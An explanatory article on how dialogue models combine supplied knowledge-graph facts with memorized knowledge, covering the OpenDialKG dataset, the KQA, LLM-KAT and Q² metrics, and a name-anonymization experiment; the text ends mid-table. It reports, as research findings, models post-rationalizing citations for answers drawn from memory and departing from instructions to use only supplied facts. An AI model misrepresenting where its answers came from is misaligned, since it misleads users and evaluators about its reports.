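# Supplied Knowledge and Model Memory in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue

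## Two sources for one reply

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is the task of producing a chatbot's next reply from the conversation so far and a set of supplied facts. These facts can be ordinary text, such as Wikipedia passages, or entries from a knowledge graph, which is a database of short factual statements. A large language model can also use what it learned in training, which includes a great deal about films, books and athletes. If its reply names the right actor, the name could have come from either source. Several research groups have tried to work out which source their models use, but this is seldom clear from the reply alone.

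### Triplets and a conversation about films

A knowledge graph links entities (such as people, films, genres and teams) through relations. A relation and the two entities it connects form a triplet, written in the order head entity, relation, tail entity, as in (Iron Man, starred_actors, Robert Downey Jr.). *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Kang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) represents the whole graph as a set of triplets (e_h, r, e_t) from E × R × E, where E is the set of all entities and R is the set of all relations.

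*Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane, 2025) includes a typical conversation in one of its prompts. One speaker asks whether the other likes Iron Man. The other says yes and calls Robert Downey Jr. a favorite. The first speaker agrees and mentions that Downey was also in Zodiac, a crime film. If a chatbot speaks next, its input contains those three turns and a few triplets, including (Zodiac, starred_actors, Robert Downey Jr.) and (Zodiac, starred_actors, Jake Gyllenhaal). It must reply in a sentence or two that fit the conversation and include the new fact about Gyllenhaal. In the original data, the person who wrote this turn said they liked crime fiction and added that Gyllenhaal also starred in the film.

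A language model reads a string of text, so the graph has to be flattened into one first. In *Graph vs. Sequence*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) put a marker before every triplet, entity and relation and join them all into one line. They also tried writing the fact as a plain sentence. Sheikhi and colleagues list the triplets under the conversation and tell the model to stick to them.

A working product would have to search for the useful triplets, and Kang and colleagues count only 12.6% of the facts directly linked to the entities under discussion as useful for the reply. Sheikhi and colleagues instead give the model the triplets that human annotators attached to that turn. The model therefore always has the fact it needs, so bad retrieval can't explain a reply that doesn't use it.

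### The OpenDialKG conversations

Most of the experiments on triplets in dialogue use one dataset, *OpenDialKG* (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019), a Facebook project that paired crowd-workers to chat. The first worker received a starting entity, such as a film, and opened the conversation. The second saw a list of facts one or two links away from that entity in the graph, picked whichever seemed most natural, and wrote a free-form reply around it. The first worker then chose from new facts linked to whatever the reply had mentioned. A session lasted about six messages.

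The result was 15,673 conversations with 91,209 turns. Most are about films (6,429 conversations) or books (5,891), and in these the second worker acted as an assistant making recommendations. The sports and music conversations are chit-chat. The facts come from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, which Moon and colleagues trimmed to 1,190,658 triplets over 100,813 entities and 1,358 relations.

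Not every turn has a fact attached. Sheikhi and colleagues count about 12,000 conversations with triplets, which they split into about 37,000 turns that each have their own triplets. Kang and colleagues report that 49% of utterances have a known correct fact, which would make the count closer to 45,000. The two groups probably divided the conversations differently.

The dataset appeals to experimenters because a person chose each fact and then wrote the reply from it, so they know which entity the reply should mention in every annotated turn. The facts are also short. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 12.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) of supplied knowledge per turn, against 141.6 in Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset whose workers talked from encyclopedia passages. With one or two triplets per turn, there can be little dispute about what the model was supposed to use. Experimenters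 also have few alternatives. Sheikhi and colleagues name their reliance on this one dataset as a limitation and attribute it to the lack of more complex ones.

Two features of the data affect all work built on it. First, the annotations are inconsistent about the direction of relations. Yang and colleagues quote a triplet that starts with the actor, (Ryan Reynolds, starred_actors, Turbo), while the Iron Man triplet starts with the film. Second, Moon's group removed obscure entities, which improved the conversations but filled the dataset with the people and films that a language model is most likely to have encountered in training. The conversations have also been public since 2019, so a recent model may have trained on some of the replies.

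### Memory, attachment and conflict

Parametric memory is the knowledge a model learned in training and can state without being given it. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that store the knowledge. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) reports that models often answer correctly when none of the documents in their input contains the answer, a sign that they are using parametric memory.

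Attachment is the degree to which a reply states the supplied facts rather than replacing them with others. Detachment is the opposite, and it need not involve the model's memory. Kang and colleagues give an example in which a small model, asked about the actor Adam Brown, says he appeared in King Kong, although the supplied graph links him to three Hobbit films. Because the claim is false, the model probably generated something plausible rather than recalling a fact.

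Older work on dialogue uses a stricter notion, faithfulness. *FaithDial* (2022) counts a reply as faithful if one or more supplied facts logically entail it, meaning that the reply must be true if those facts are. *Do LLMs actually use relations in a KG?* (Okonkwo and Arpinar, 2026) gives an example reply in which Robert Downey Jr. stars in Iron Man, "the 2008 Marvel superhero film". The reply is attached to the supplied triplet where it names the actor, but the triplet doesn't include the year or the studio, so the reply as a whole fails the FaithDial test. It would pass a measure of attachment that only looks for the tail entity, such as Sheikhi's LLM-KAT.

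Context-memory conflict arises when a supplied fact contradicts the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from conflict among the supplied texts and from conflict within the memory, which appears when a model answers the same question differently after it is reworded. A false triplet about a film the model has never encountered does not create a context-memory conflict, so an experimenter who wants one has to check first that the model's memory contains the fact being contradicted.

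### Attached is not the same as true

A supplied fact can be wrong, and then the attached reply is wrong with it. Suppose a user asks who is in Iron Man:

| Supplied triplet | Reply | Attached? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Iron Man, starred_actors, Robert Downey Jr.) | "Robert Downey Jr. is in it." | Yes | Yes |
| (Iron Man, starred_actors, Jake Gyllenhaal) | "Jake Gyllenhaal is in it." | Yes | No |
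| (Iron Man, starred_actors, Jake Gyllenhaal) | "Robert Downey Jr. is in it." | No | Yes |
| (Iron Man, starred_actors, Robert Downey Jr.) | "Jake Gyllenhaal is in it." | No | No |

The same sentence about Downey is attached in one case and detached in the other because the triplet beside it has changed. Attachment depends on how the reply relates to the input, which is separate from whether the reply is true of the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls these two properties "faithfulness" and "factuality", and notes that some authors use the terms interchangeably. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, counts a true statement as a hallucination when it departs from the source, so a summary that calls water odorless fails if the passage claims that water has a smell.

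A model that is better than another at using a supplied document can be worse at answering from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on long answers that had to stay within a given document and on factual questions that they had to answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the documents and 57.1% from memory, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and 30.6%. The two sets of questions are not equally hard, so the gap between one model's scores means little. But if both scores depended on a single skill, it would be hard to explain why each model did better than the other on one set.

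Fluency is separate from both attachment and truthfulness. All four replies in the table are equally good English. The reply "Iron Man starred_actors Robert Downey Jr." would be attached and truthful, but it isn't natural English. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) therefore requires a reply to be both faithful to the evidence and natural at that point in the conversation, so copying the evidence is not enough. Fluency can also make detachment harder for a reader to notice, because a fluent sentence about the wrong film looks much like one about the right film.

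### When the supplied facts should win

Supplied facts are often meant to override the model's memory. That memory can become outdated after training ends, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common cause of conflict between input and memory. Private data is an even clearer case, because a model should not guess a customer's order history from what such histories usually look like.

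If a user just wants the right answer, it hardly matters whether the model recalls it or finds it in the supplied text. Recall becomes a fault when the instructions exclude it, as they did in the experiments of *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, which told models to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer. The supplied text is also sometimes wrong. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that blindly following the context can be particularly harmful when one model is evaluating another's output.

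Ideally, a model would follow the context it is given on facts that change and rely more on its memory for facts that don't. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that her group found roughly the reverse. They gave models contexts that contradicted static facts, facts that change over time, and facts that depend on point of view. The models followed the context most readily on the static facts. Augenstein thinks the question of when context should override memory at all is underexplored.

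### Why a correct reply does not reveal its source

In the first row of the table, Robert Downey Jr. appears in both the triplet and the reply, but any large model would probably have named him without the triplet. This problem is central to Okonkwo and Arpinar's study of dialogue systems. They argue that researchers took the good replies of earlier systems as a sign that the graph had helped, when those replies were equally compatible with a model that had not used the graph. A high attachment score has the same weakness. It shows that the reply agrees with the supplied fact, but a reply from memory would also agree whenever the fact is true and well known.

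The same problem arises in systems that cite documents. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital and cites a document that confirms it. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have drawn the answer from memory and then searched for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output, including the citation, is the same in both cases. They therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also causally influenced it. They estimate that up to 57% of citations lack this influence.

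Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, studied six models that answered questions from retrieved passages, and tested ways to detect whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory. To get reliable labels, they replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that still gave the original value must have been using memory. Depending on the model, this was true of 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. The researchers then looked for a way to identify those claims without asking twice. Checking whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance on any of the six models. The best signal compared the probability the model gave the disputed word with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which Abbas and colleagues judge too weak to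 act on. They attribute this to the signal detecting what a model knew rather than what it used.

### Three ways to pull the sources apart

What does work, at least partly, is to change the input so that the two sources can no longer give the same answer.

An experimenter can replace names with codes in both the conversation and the triplets, so that Iron Man becomes F1 and Robert Downey Jr. becomes P1. Knowledge of films cannot supply the code "P1", so a reply that uses it correctly must have taken it from the input. Sheikhi and colleagues use this anonymization more to push models toward the supplied facts than to test them. However, a conversation about F1 and P1 is unusual, and a model may behave differently in it than when it can see the names.

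Another option is to change the supplied fact. For one of their tests, Kang and colleagues randomly changed the tail entities of the correct triplets, so that a model relying on its training would miss the new name. Okonkwo and Arpinar kept both entities and changed the relation, so that Downey became the writer of Iron Man instead of its star. Because memory and input now conflict, it is easy to tell which one the reply used. But a model that rejects a false fact might still have used a true one. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested, with 14 billion parameters, reported the false value but also gave the one it remembered and disputed the source. How a model responds to a passage it disputes is weak evidence of how it uses passages that don't conflict with its memory.

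Finally, the experimenter can invent the entities. A model cannot have memorized a film that does not exist, so if it names the lead actor correctly, it took the name from the triplet. This is the clearest evidence that a model can use the facts it is given. It does not show what the model does when it has also memorized an answer. Testing that requires supplying the same kinds of fact about famous entities and comparing the results.

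## Questioning the reply with KQA and LLM-KAT

Any experiment on the input also requires checking which facts thousands of replies state. Two automatic tests do this for OpenDialKG. Both treat the reply as a passage that may contain the answer to a question about a triplet. Knowledge-verifying Question Answering (KQA), from 2023, uses a small model trained to find the answer, while the Knowledge Attachment Test (LLM-KAT), from 2025, prompts a large language model to find it.

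### Why word overlap is not enough

Older scores compare the chatbot's reply with the reply a person wrote at the same point in the conversation. BLEU, from machine translation, depends on how many of the chatbot's words and short phrases also occur in the human reply. ROUGE, from research on summaries, depends mainly on how much of the human reply appears in the chatbot's. Both scores give a film title no more weight than any other words.

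Word-overlap metrics can score a false reply above a true one. In an example from Kang and colleagues, the human reply to a question about the actor Adam Brown was "Yes, he was in the movie The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey." Suppose one chatbot replies, "Yes, he was in the movie King Kong," which is false, and another replies, "Adam Brown starred in The Hobbit: The Desolation of Smaug," which is true and in the supplied graph. Six of the false reply's eight words match the human reply (75%), but only four of the true reply's ten words do (40%). The false reply therefore scores higher on the share of matching words, the simplest component of BLEU. It also scores higher on ROUGE's measure, because it covers six of the human reply's eleven words and the true reply covers four.

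Kang's results show the same insensitivity. The group trained T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, to write replies with and without facts from the graph. Adding every fact linked to the entities under discussion raised the single-word BLEU score only from 15.79 to 15.95, while the share of replies with a correct entity, as measured by KQA, rose from 12.25% to 43.58%. Giving the model exactly the right fact raised BLEU to 18.47. But a larger model, BART-base, reached 17.38 with no facts, and Kang and colleagues attribute its higher overlap scores to more natural sentences, so a two-point gain in BLEU could come from either better facts or better English.

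### KQA: any correct answer will do

To build KQA, Kang and colleagues collected the human replies in OpenDialKG that name an entity from the graph. For each reply, they searched the whole graph for a triplet linking an entity earlier in the conversation to an entity in the reply. They then removed the entity in the reply from the triplet to make a question. In the Adam Brown conversation, the question is which film Brown starred in.

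They then trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, to find the answers by marking a stretch of the text it was given. To vary the training data, they replaced the correct entity with other plausible ones in both the triplet and the reply, ending up with about 200,000 examples. These replacements probably also discouraged BERT from memorizing who starred in what, since the right answer was whichever name the altered reply contained. On examples held back from training, BERT scored 88.89 out of 100 on answer F1, which measures word overlap between the extracted answer and the correct one.

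To test a chatbot, the experimenter adds its reply to the conversation so far and gives BERT the whole text along with the question. Any answer that the graph supports counts as correct. For Adam Brown, any of the three Hobbit films would be correct and King Kong would be wrong, so KQA ranks the two imaginary chatbots correctly. BERT also handles shortened names better than a search for exact names. It found a correct entity in 93.30% of the human replies, while the search found one in 85.75%.

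Human ratings give KQA some support. Kang and colleagues had 46 annotators rate a sample of replies, and the ratings for informativeness correlated moderately with KQA (0.42). However, informativeness is not quite what KQA is supposed to measure.

The main difficulty in using KQA to separate the two sources of knowledge is that it accepts any correct answer, wherever the chatbot got it. The question comes from the full graph and may concern a fact that was never in the chatbot's input. With no facts supplied, BART-base passed 31.17% of the time, against 12.25% for T5-small, and Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model holds more knowledge in its parameters. Some of the 31% may have other causes, such as BART-base's training on similar conversations or BERT finding the answer in the conversation history. None of it can come from attachment to supplied facts, because the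 model was given no facts.

The runs without facts are still useful because they give the other scores a baseline. When both models received facts by the same method, T5-small gained 26 points over its baseline and BART-base gained 19. BART-base still had the higher total (49.80% against 38.54%), so a reader who saw only the totals would conclude that it made more use of the facts.

### LLM-KAT: only the supplied answer counts

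LLM-KAT checks more narrowly whether the reply states the particular triplet that the chatbot received for that turn. Sheikhi and colleagues first remove one entity from the triplet, so that (Zodiac, starred_actors, Jake Gyllenhaal) becomes (Zodiac, starred_actors, X). They then give the incomplete triplet and the chatbot's reply to DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and ask it for the missing entity.

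The answer must be an exact substring of the reply. If the reply is "Jake Gyllenhaal starred as well," the extractor should return "Jake Gyllenhaal". It lists every name that fits, or returns the label IS_IMPOSSIBLE if nothing does. To save time, each prompt contains 20 replies with their triplets, and the extractor returns 20 lines. A formula then compares each extracted name with the entity that Sheikhi and colleagues removed.

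The option to find no answer comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced it because question-answering systems tended to guess when a passage didn't contain the answer. The test added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions, written to look like answerable ones. A strong system that had scored 86% on the earlier version scored only 66% on the new one. KQA's version of BERT has no option to find no answer, so it always marks something.

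LLM-KAT also differs from KQA in that its extractor sees the reply without the conversation. "Jake Gyllenhaal starred as well" doesn't mention Zodiac, so the extractor has to assume that this is the film the speaker means. That is usually correct, but the same reply about another film could also pass, so LLM-KAT is a much better check on the missing entity than on the rest of the triplet.

The published procedure also has no rule for scoring cases where the extractor returns several names. If only the best match counts, a chatbot could name five actors and get full marks because one of them was in the triplet.

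Sheikhi and colleagues average the scores in two ways. The per-turn average gives every reply equal weight, while the per-session average takes the mean within each conversation and then the mean across conversations. If one conversation has four replies that each score 100 and another has a single reply that scores zero, the per-turn average is 80 and the per-session average is 50. In the actual results, the per-session average is half a point to two points higher for every model, so conversations with more scored replies must have done slightly worse.

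### Scoring a name

The formula is answer F1, which dates from the original *SQuAD* (2016). It ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and treats each answer as a bag of words, so their order doesn't matter. *BOS Summary* (2026), which applies the same measure to questions asked in conversation, writes it out in terms of precision (P) and recall (R):

P = shared words ÷ words in the extracted answer

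R = shared words ÷ words in the correct answer

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the two answers share no words, F1 is zero. Suppose the correct answer is "Robert Downey Jr." and the extractor returns "Robert Downey". Both extracted words are correct, so P is 1. They cover two of the three correct words, so R is 2/3. F1 is then (2 × 1 × 2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3), which is 0.8. Other answers can do better or worse:

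| Extracted answer | P | R | F1 | Right person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Downey Jr. | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Robert Downey | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Robert Downey Sr. | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | No |
| Downey | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Robert De Niro | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |
| RDJ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The scoring formula gives Robert Downey Jr.'s father a higher score than the actor's own surname, and Robert De Niro a higher score than the initials "RDJ". Sheikhi and colleagues use a language model to hide names partly because rule-based software would miss the nickname "RDJ", but their scoring formula misses it too.

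*SQuAD* reduces the problem by collecting several human answers to each question and keeping the best match. Even then, one person's answers scored only 86.8% against the others', mostly because people disagreed about inessential words. LLM-KAT compares each answer with only one entity, taken from the triplet. A score of 87 could therefore come from a mixture of full names, partial names and wrong people who share a first name, just as easily as from 87% of the replies naming the right entity.

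This matters when an experimenter replaces names with placeholders. A placeholder such as P1 is a single word with no nickname or short form, so it scores either 1 or 0. A model that shortens a real name to "Downey" loses half a point, but it can't lose points that way with P1. Some of the improvement after anonymization could therefore come from the formula, even if the model uses its facts no differently. The effect is probably small because language models mostly write names in full, but Sheikhi and colleagues don't report how often their models shortened one.

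### The 20,000 unanswerable pairs

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the extractor on 20,000 artificial pairs in which it should find no answer. Each "reply" was the same sentence with a different name in it. For the triplet (GOT, written_by, X), where GOT stands for Game of Thrones, the sentence was "George R.R. Martin is not found in the database." It contains the correct name but doesn't say that Martin wrote anything, so the right output is IS_IMPOSSIBLE.

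LLM-KAT flagged 78.92% of the pairs and returned an answer for the other 21.08%, or about 4,200. KQA returned an answer for all of them.

KQA's result is less informative than it looks, because KQA gives BERT no way to decline and the sentence contained only one plausible name. It does show that a reply can earn full marks in KQA for mentioning the right name in a sentence about something else.

For LLM-KAT, an error rate of 21% is substantial, because no human reader would find the sentence difficult. But the sentence is very unlike a real reply. It always includes the correct name, so the test doesn't cover a chatbot that changes the subject or names a different actor. And because every pair is unanswerable, the test can't detect the opposite error, in which the extractor returns IS_IMPOSSIBLE for a reply that does state the fact. An extractor that always returned IS_IMPOSSIBLE would score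 100%. To estimate both kinds of error, Sheikhi and colleagues would have needed human-labeled real replies, some that state the fact and some that don't.

### When the reply leaves the fact out

Flagging missing answers is an improvement over KQA, but Sheikhi and colleagues average F1 only over the replies in which the extractor found an answer. A chatbot's score therefore doesn't fall when it ignores its triplet and says "I love crime films too!"

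This can reverse a ranking. Take two invented systems that each write 100 replies, and count a right entity as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

| | Right | Wrong | Silent | Score on answered replies | Score on all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 85.7 | 60 |
| System B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90.0 | 45 |

System B has the better LLM-KAT score, although it conveyed the supplied fact 15 fewer times. To convert one score into the other, a reader needs to know how often each system was silent, which the paper doesn't report for any model.

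The same uncertainty affects comparisons of one model under two conditions. Suppose a model scores 85 on its answered replies when it can see the names and 90 when it can't, which is about the gain that Sheikhi and colleagues report for their larger models. If its share of silent replies also rose from 10% to 15%, its score on all replies would be 76.5 in both conditions. There is no evidence that this happened, but hiding the names makes a conversation stranger, and a model might well respond by saying less.

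There is good reason to count silent replies separately from wrong ones. A reply that doesn't mention the cast of Zodiac doesn't replace the supplied fact with another, so it isn't detached in the way that a wrong name is. This is a weaker reason to leave silent replies out entirely, because the human speaker had used a fact at each of these turns and the prompt included an instruction to stick to it. The extractor already labels silent replies, so publishing their number would take no extra work.

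### Checking the reply's own claims

LLM-KAT and KQA both start from a triplet, so neither measures what else a reply adds. If a chatbot given the Gyllenhaal triplet replies, "Jake Gyllenhaal is in Zodiac, which came out in 1999," the reply still gets an F1 of 1, although the film came out in 2007.

Additions like this are a large part of what Sheikhi and colleagues set out to study. Their first example of detachment is an assumption that a model added from its own memory. In a later example, a model wrongly assumes that Julia Roberts is Tom Hanks's wife. LLM-KAT would detect such an assumption only if it changed the entity that fills the gap.

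*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) works in the other direction, starting with the reply and checking its claims against the supplied text. Software marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, and a language model writes a question that each one answers. A second model then looks for the answer in the supplied text and can return no answer. If the reply says that coffee is very acidic and the source says it is slightly acidic, the question is "What is very acidic?" The second model finds no answer in the source, so the claim scores zero.

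If it does find an answer, the method compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1. Otherwise, a third model checks whether the source's answer implies the reply's, so "Los Angeles" can match "LA". An implied answer scores 1 and a contradictory one scores 0. If the model finds neither relation, the method uses answer F1. The reply's score is the average over all its questions. A similar comparison would have counted "RDJ" as a match in LLM-KAT, provided the comparing model could link the nickname to the full name.

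To see whether Q² scores matched human judgment, the researchers labeled 1,088 replies from two older chatbots that talked from Wikipedia passages. Replies consistent with the passage averaged 0.70 for one chatbot and 0.76 for the other, while inconsistent replies averaged 0.24 and 0.14. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method classified 77.3% of the replies correctly. It did much better at ranking whole systems. When the researchers simulated systems with different shares of inconsistent replies, Q² scores correlated with the human labels at 0.98, compared with 0.88 for plain word overlap between reply and source and 0.31 for BLEU. Most of the advantage over word overlap is therefore in judging single replies.

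Q² has trouble with small talk. One chatbot, supplied with a sentence about the color purple, replied that purple was its favorite color and that it lies between red and blue. The second half is faithful to the source. But one of the two questions Q² produced was "What is purple?", and the reply's answer, "my favorite color", didn't match the source's answer. Q² discards questions that contain "my" or "your", but here "my" was in the answer. For about 20% of randomly chosen replies, Q² produced no usable question and compared the whole reply with the whole source instead.

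It also gives a chatbot no reason to use the fact it received, since a reply with one trivial but supported claim gets full marks. The following table shows how the three tests should treat four replies to the Gyllenhaal triplet, provided that every component works as intended and the triplet is first written out as a sentence for Q²:

| Reply | KQA | LLM-KAT | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jake Gyllenhaal is in Zodiac." | Pass | 1 | 1 |
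| "Jake Gyllenhaal is in Zodiac, which came out in 1999." | Pass | 1 | Partial |
| "Mark Ruffalo is in Zodiac." | Pass, if the graph lists him | 0 | 0 |
| "I love crime films!" | Forced guess | Left out | 0.5 by default |

Mark Ruffalo is in the film, so the third reply is true but detached, and only KQA accepts it. The second reply would lose marks in Q² even with the correct date, because the triplet doesn't contain a date. That strictness is useful for finding out where a model gets its facts, since a correct date that isn't in the input is good evidence of memory.

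### Can the extractor's memory affect the score?

DeepSeek-R1-32B has facts about films in its memory too. Sheikhi and colleagues also tested this model, so in some experiments it examined its own replies. If it uses its memory when it reads a reply, a test meant to separate remembered facts from supplied ones would mix them again.

Because an answer must be an exact substring of the reply, the extractor can't supply a name that isn't there. It can still use its memory to choose between two names in the reply, or to read a relation into a sentence that doesn't express one. The second possibility might explain some of the errors on the unanswerable pairs. Nothing in "George R.R. Martin is not found in the database" connects Martin with Game of Thrones, but any large model has learned that connection in training. The extractor may instead have picked the only person's name in the reply. Repeating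 the test with invented authors and books would help show which explanation is right.

KQA has some protection here because Kang and colleagues trained BERT on replies with replaced names. It needed this protection because they drew the training examples from all of OpenDialKG, apparently including the conversations they later used to test their chatbots.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze looked for this kind of bias in a model that grades answers. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, free-text answers along with the correct ones, and asked it to label each answer correct, partially correct or incorrect without fact-checking or using its knowledge of the world. Some of the correct answers came from passages that contradicted what models tend to answer from memory. Two people with expertise in language processing labeled the same 50 examples.

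The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each of them.

In the published example, the question is whether one can treat a toothache at home. The passage says yes and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The answer being judged repeats all this. GPT-4o should have accepted it, since the correct answer is simply "yes", but marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous and wrong.

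This is suggestive, but the experiment was small. If the three labels were equally common, kappas of 0.79 and 0.90 would correspond to agreement on about 43 and 47 of the 50 examples, a difference of about four answers. In the toothache example, GPT-4o might have rejected motor oil because OpenAI trains its models to avoid endorsing harmful advice, even if its memory played no part. On the other hand, the researchers had tried several grading prompts and kept the one whose grades best matched people's, so 0.79 may be too high.

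The extractor in LLM-KAT has an easier task than GPT-4o had, because it only copies out a name and a formula does the grading. *Task Matters* also found that false passages hardly affected models that only had to copy a sentence. The triplets in Sheikhi's experiments are mostly true, so the extractor seldom had to report something that contradicted its memory. The risk is greater in experiments that supply false facts. If a chatbot faithfully repeats that Jake Gyllenhaal stars in Iron Man, an extractor whose memory contradicts this might return IS_IMPOSSIBLE, and a perfectly attached reply would be left out of the average.

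Memory could also affect the comparison between visible and hidden names. When names are visible, the extractor may credit a vague reply with stating a fact that the extractor has memorized. It has no memorized facts about F2 and P2. This would inflate the scores for visible names and make anonymization seem less effective than it is, whereas the scoring of shortened names would make it seem more effective. An experimenter could check for the first effect by replacing the names in finished replies with codes just before extraction and seeing whether the scores change. Sheikhi and colleagues report no such check, and they don't compare LLM-KAT's scores with human readers' judgments.

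## Replacing names with placeholders in OpenDialKG

Sheikhi and colleagues built LLM-KAT to test a remedy for detachment. They suspected that models stray from their supplied facts because they recognize the films and people under discussion, so hiding the names should help. They had a language model replace the names in OpenDialKG with codes, generated replies to both versions of the dataset, and compared the scores. All seven models scored higher without the names, by 0.3 to 6 points out of 100, but the reason is less clear.

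### How QwQ hides the names

The anonymizer was QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ first lists every entity in the conversation and its triplets, and gives each one a type and a code. It then writes out the conversation again with codes in place of names, and does the same with the triplets. The letter shows the type, so P1 is a person, F1 a film, T1 a team and G1 a genre. (The film code F1 has nothing to do with answer F1, the score.)

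QwQ's prompt includes a finished example, which is the Iron Man conversation. These are some of its sentences, slightly shortened, and two of its triplets:

| With names | With codes |
|---|---|
| Do you like Iron Man? | Do you like F1? |
| Robert Downey Jr. is a favorite. | P1 is a favorite. |
| He also was in Zodiac, a crime fiction film. | He also was in F2, a G2 film. |
| Jake Gyllenhaal starred as well. | P2 starred as well. |
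| (Zodiac, starred_actors, Robert Downey Jr.) | (F2, starred_actors, P1) |
| (Zodiac, starred_actors, Jake Gyllenhaal) | (F2, starred_actors, P2) |

Each entity keeps its code throughout a conversation, so a reader can still follow who appeared in what. But the genres have codes too, so nothing shows that F2 is a crime film. A model given only "G2" can't add anything specific about crime films, so it may have little to include in its reply except the supplied fact.

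Some clues to the entities' identities remain, because relations keep their ordinary names and the speakers' descriptions are left unchanged. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) notes that in a similar scheme, a description can sometimes identify the entity behind a code. If a speaker mentions that F1 is about a billionaire who builds a suit of armor, a model could easily guess the film.

Sheikhi and colleagues did not check QwQ's output and treat its anonymization as perfect, which is probably optimistic. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) used a language model trained specifically to hide names, and it found only a little over 91% of them. If QwQ missed a name in the conversation but replaced it in the triplet, the chatbot would have trouble connecting the two, and the anonymized scores would probably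 be lower.

QwQ's rewriting could also have raised those scores. QwQ wrote out each conversation from scratch, so it may have corrected the crowd-workers' typing and grammar, and a tidier conversation may be easier to answer. The two datasets would then differ in more than the replaced names. The rewriting was also slow, taking 12 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 2.3 hours for generating replies.

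### Seven models with and without names

The experiment tested Qwen2.5, an ordinary chat model, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, each in versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Sheikhi and colleagues later added QwQ as a stronger model. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025 and belong to one family, because DeepSeek made its R1 models of these sizes by training Qwen2.5 models further, and QwQ is also a Qwen model. The researchers suggest that their method generalizes across model types, but they did not test it outside this family.

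Each model received the conversation so far, the triplets, and a short prompt asking for a fact-based reply of no more than two or three sentences. The prompt ended with "Remember to stick to the knowledge." The table gives the per-turn answer F1, along with the changes in two measures of quality:

| Model | F1 with names | F1 with codes | Change in F1 | Change in naturalness | Change in coherence |
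|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 76.04 | 76.37 | +0.33 | −3.47 | −0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.38 | 83.86 | +1.48 | −2.77 | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 84.84 | 89.19 | +4.35 | −2.21 | −0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83.87 | 88.91 | +5.04 | +0.43 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 85.56 | 89.75 | +4.19 | −1.93 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.57 | 90.14 | +3.57 | −1.36 | −0.06 |
| QwQ 32B | 85.21 | 91.20 | +5.99 | +1.14 | +0.72 |

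The models with at least 14 billion parameters gained 3.6 to 6 points, and the two smallest gained much less. Larger models generally memorize more facts, so they may have had more to gain from hiding the names. Alternatively, the smallest models may have confused the placeholders, which would have offset some of the benefit. QwQ gained the most, possibly because it had written the anonymized conversations and its own wording was unusually easy for it to follow.

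Sheikhi and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, although their settings let a model give a different reply each time. Chance is still unlikely to explain the larger gains, because with about 37,000 turns in each dataset, random variation should move a score by only a few tenths of a point. The smallest DeepSeek model's gain of 0.33 is within that range, so it could easily be luck.

The group also compared the two 7B models, with names visible, to DialogGSR, a 2024 system by Park and colleagues. On the 759 turns the group could match between the two datasets, DialogGSR had an answer F1 of 55.59, DeepSeek 78.19 and Qwen 85.16. Sheikhi and colleagues take this as support for using large models without further training. But DialogGSR writes its replies with T5-small, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. It is also designed to find its own facts in the graph, whereas the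 larger models received triplets that human annotators had chosen. The comparison therefore mixes differences in finding facts with differences in using them, and it doesn't test whether hiding names works.

### Stricter instructions

If a model neglects its supplied facts, an obvious and much easier remedy is to instruct it more firmly to use them. Sheikhi and colleagues tried this on the three DeepSeek models. Their detailed prompt limits the model to facts that the triplets directly support and forbids inference and speculation, but it lets the model rephrase or combine triplets so that the reply sounds natural.

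| DeepSeek-R1 | Short prompt, names | Short prompt, codes | Detailed prompt, names | Detailed prompt, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
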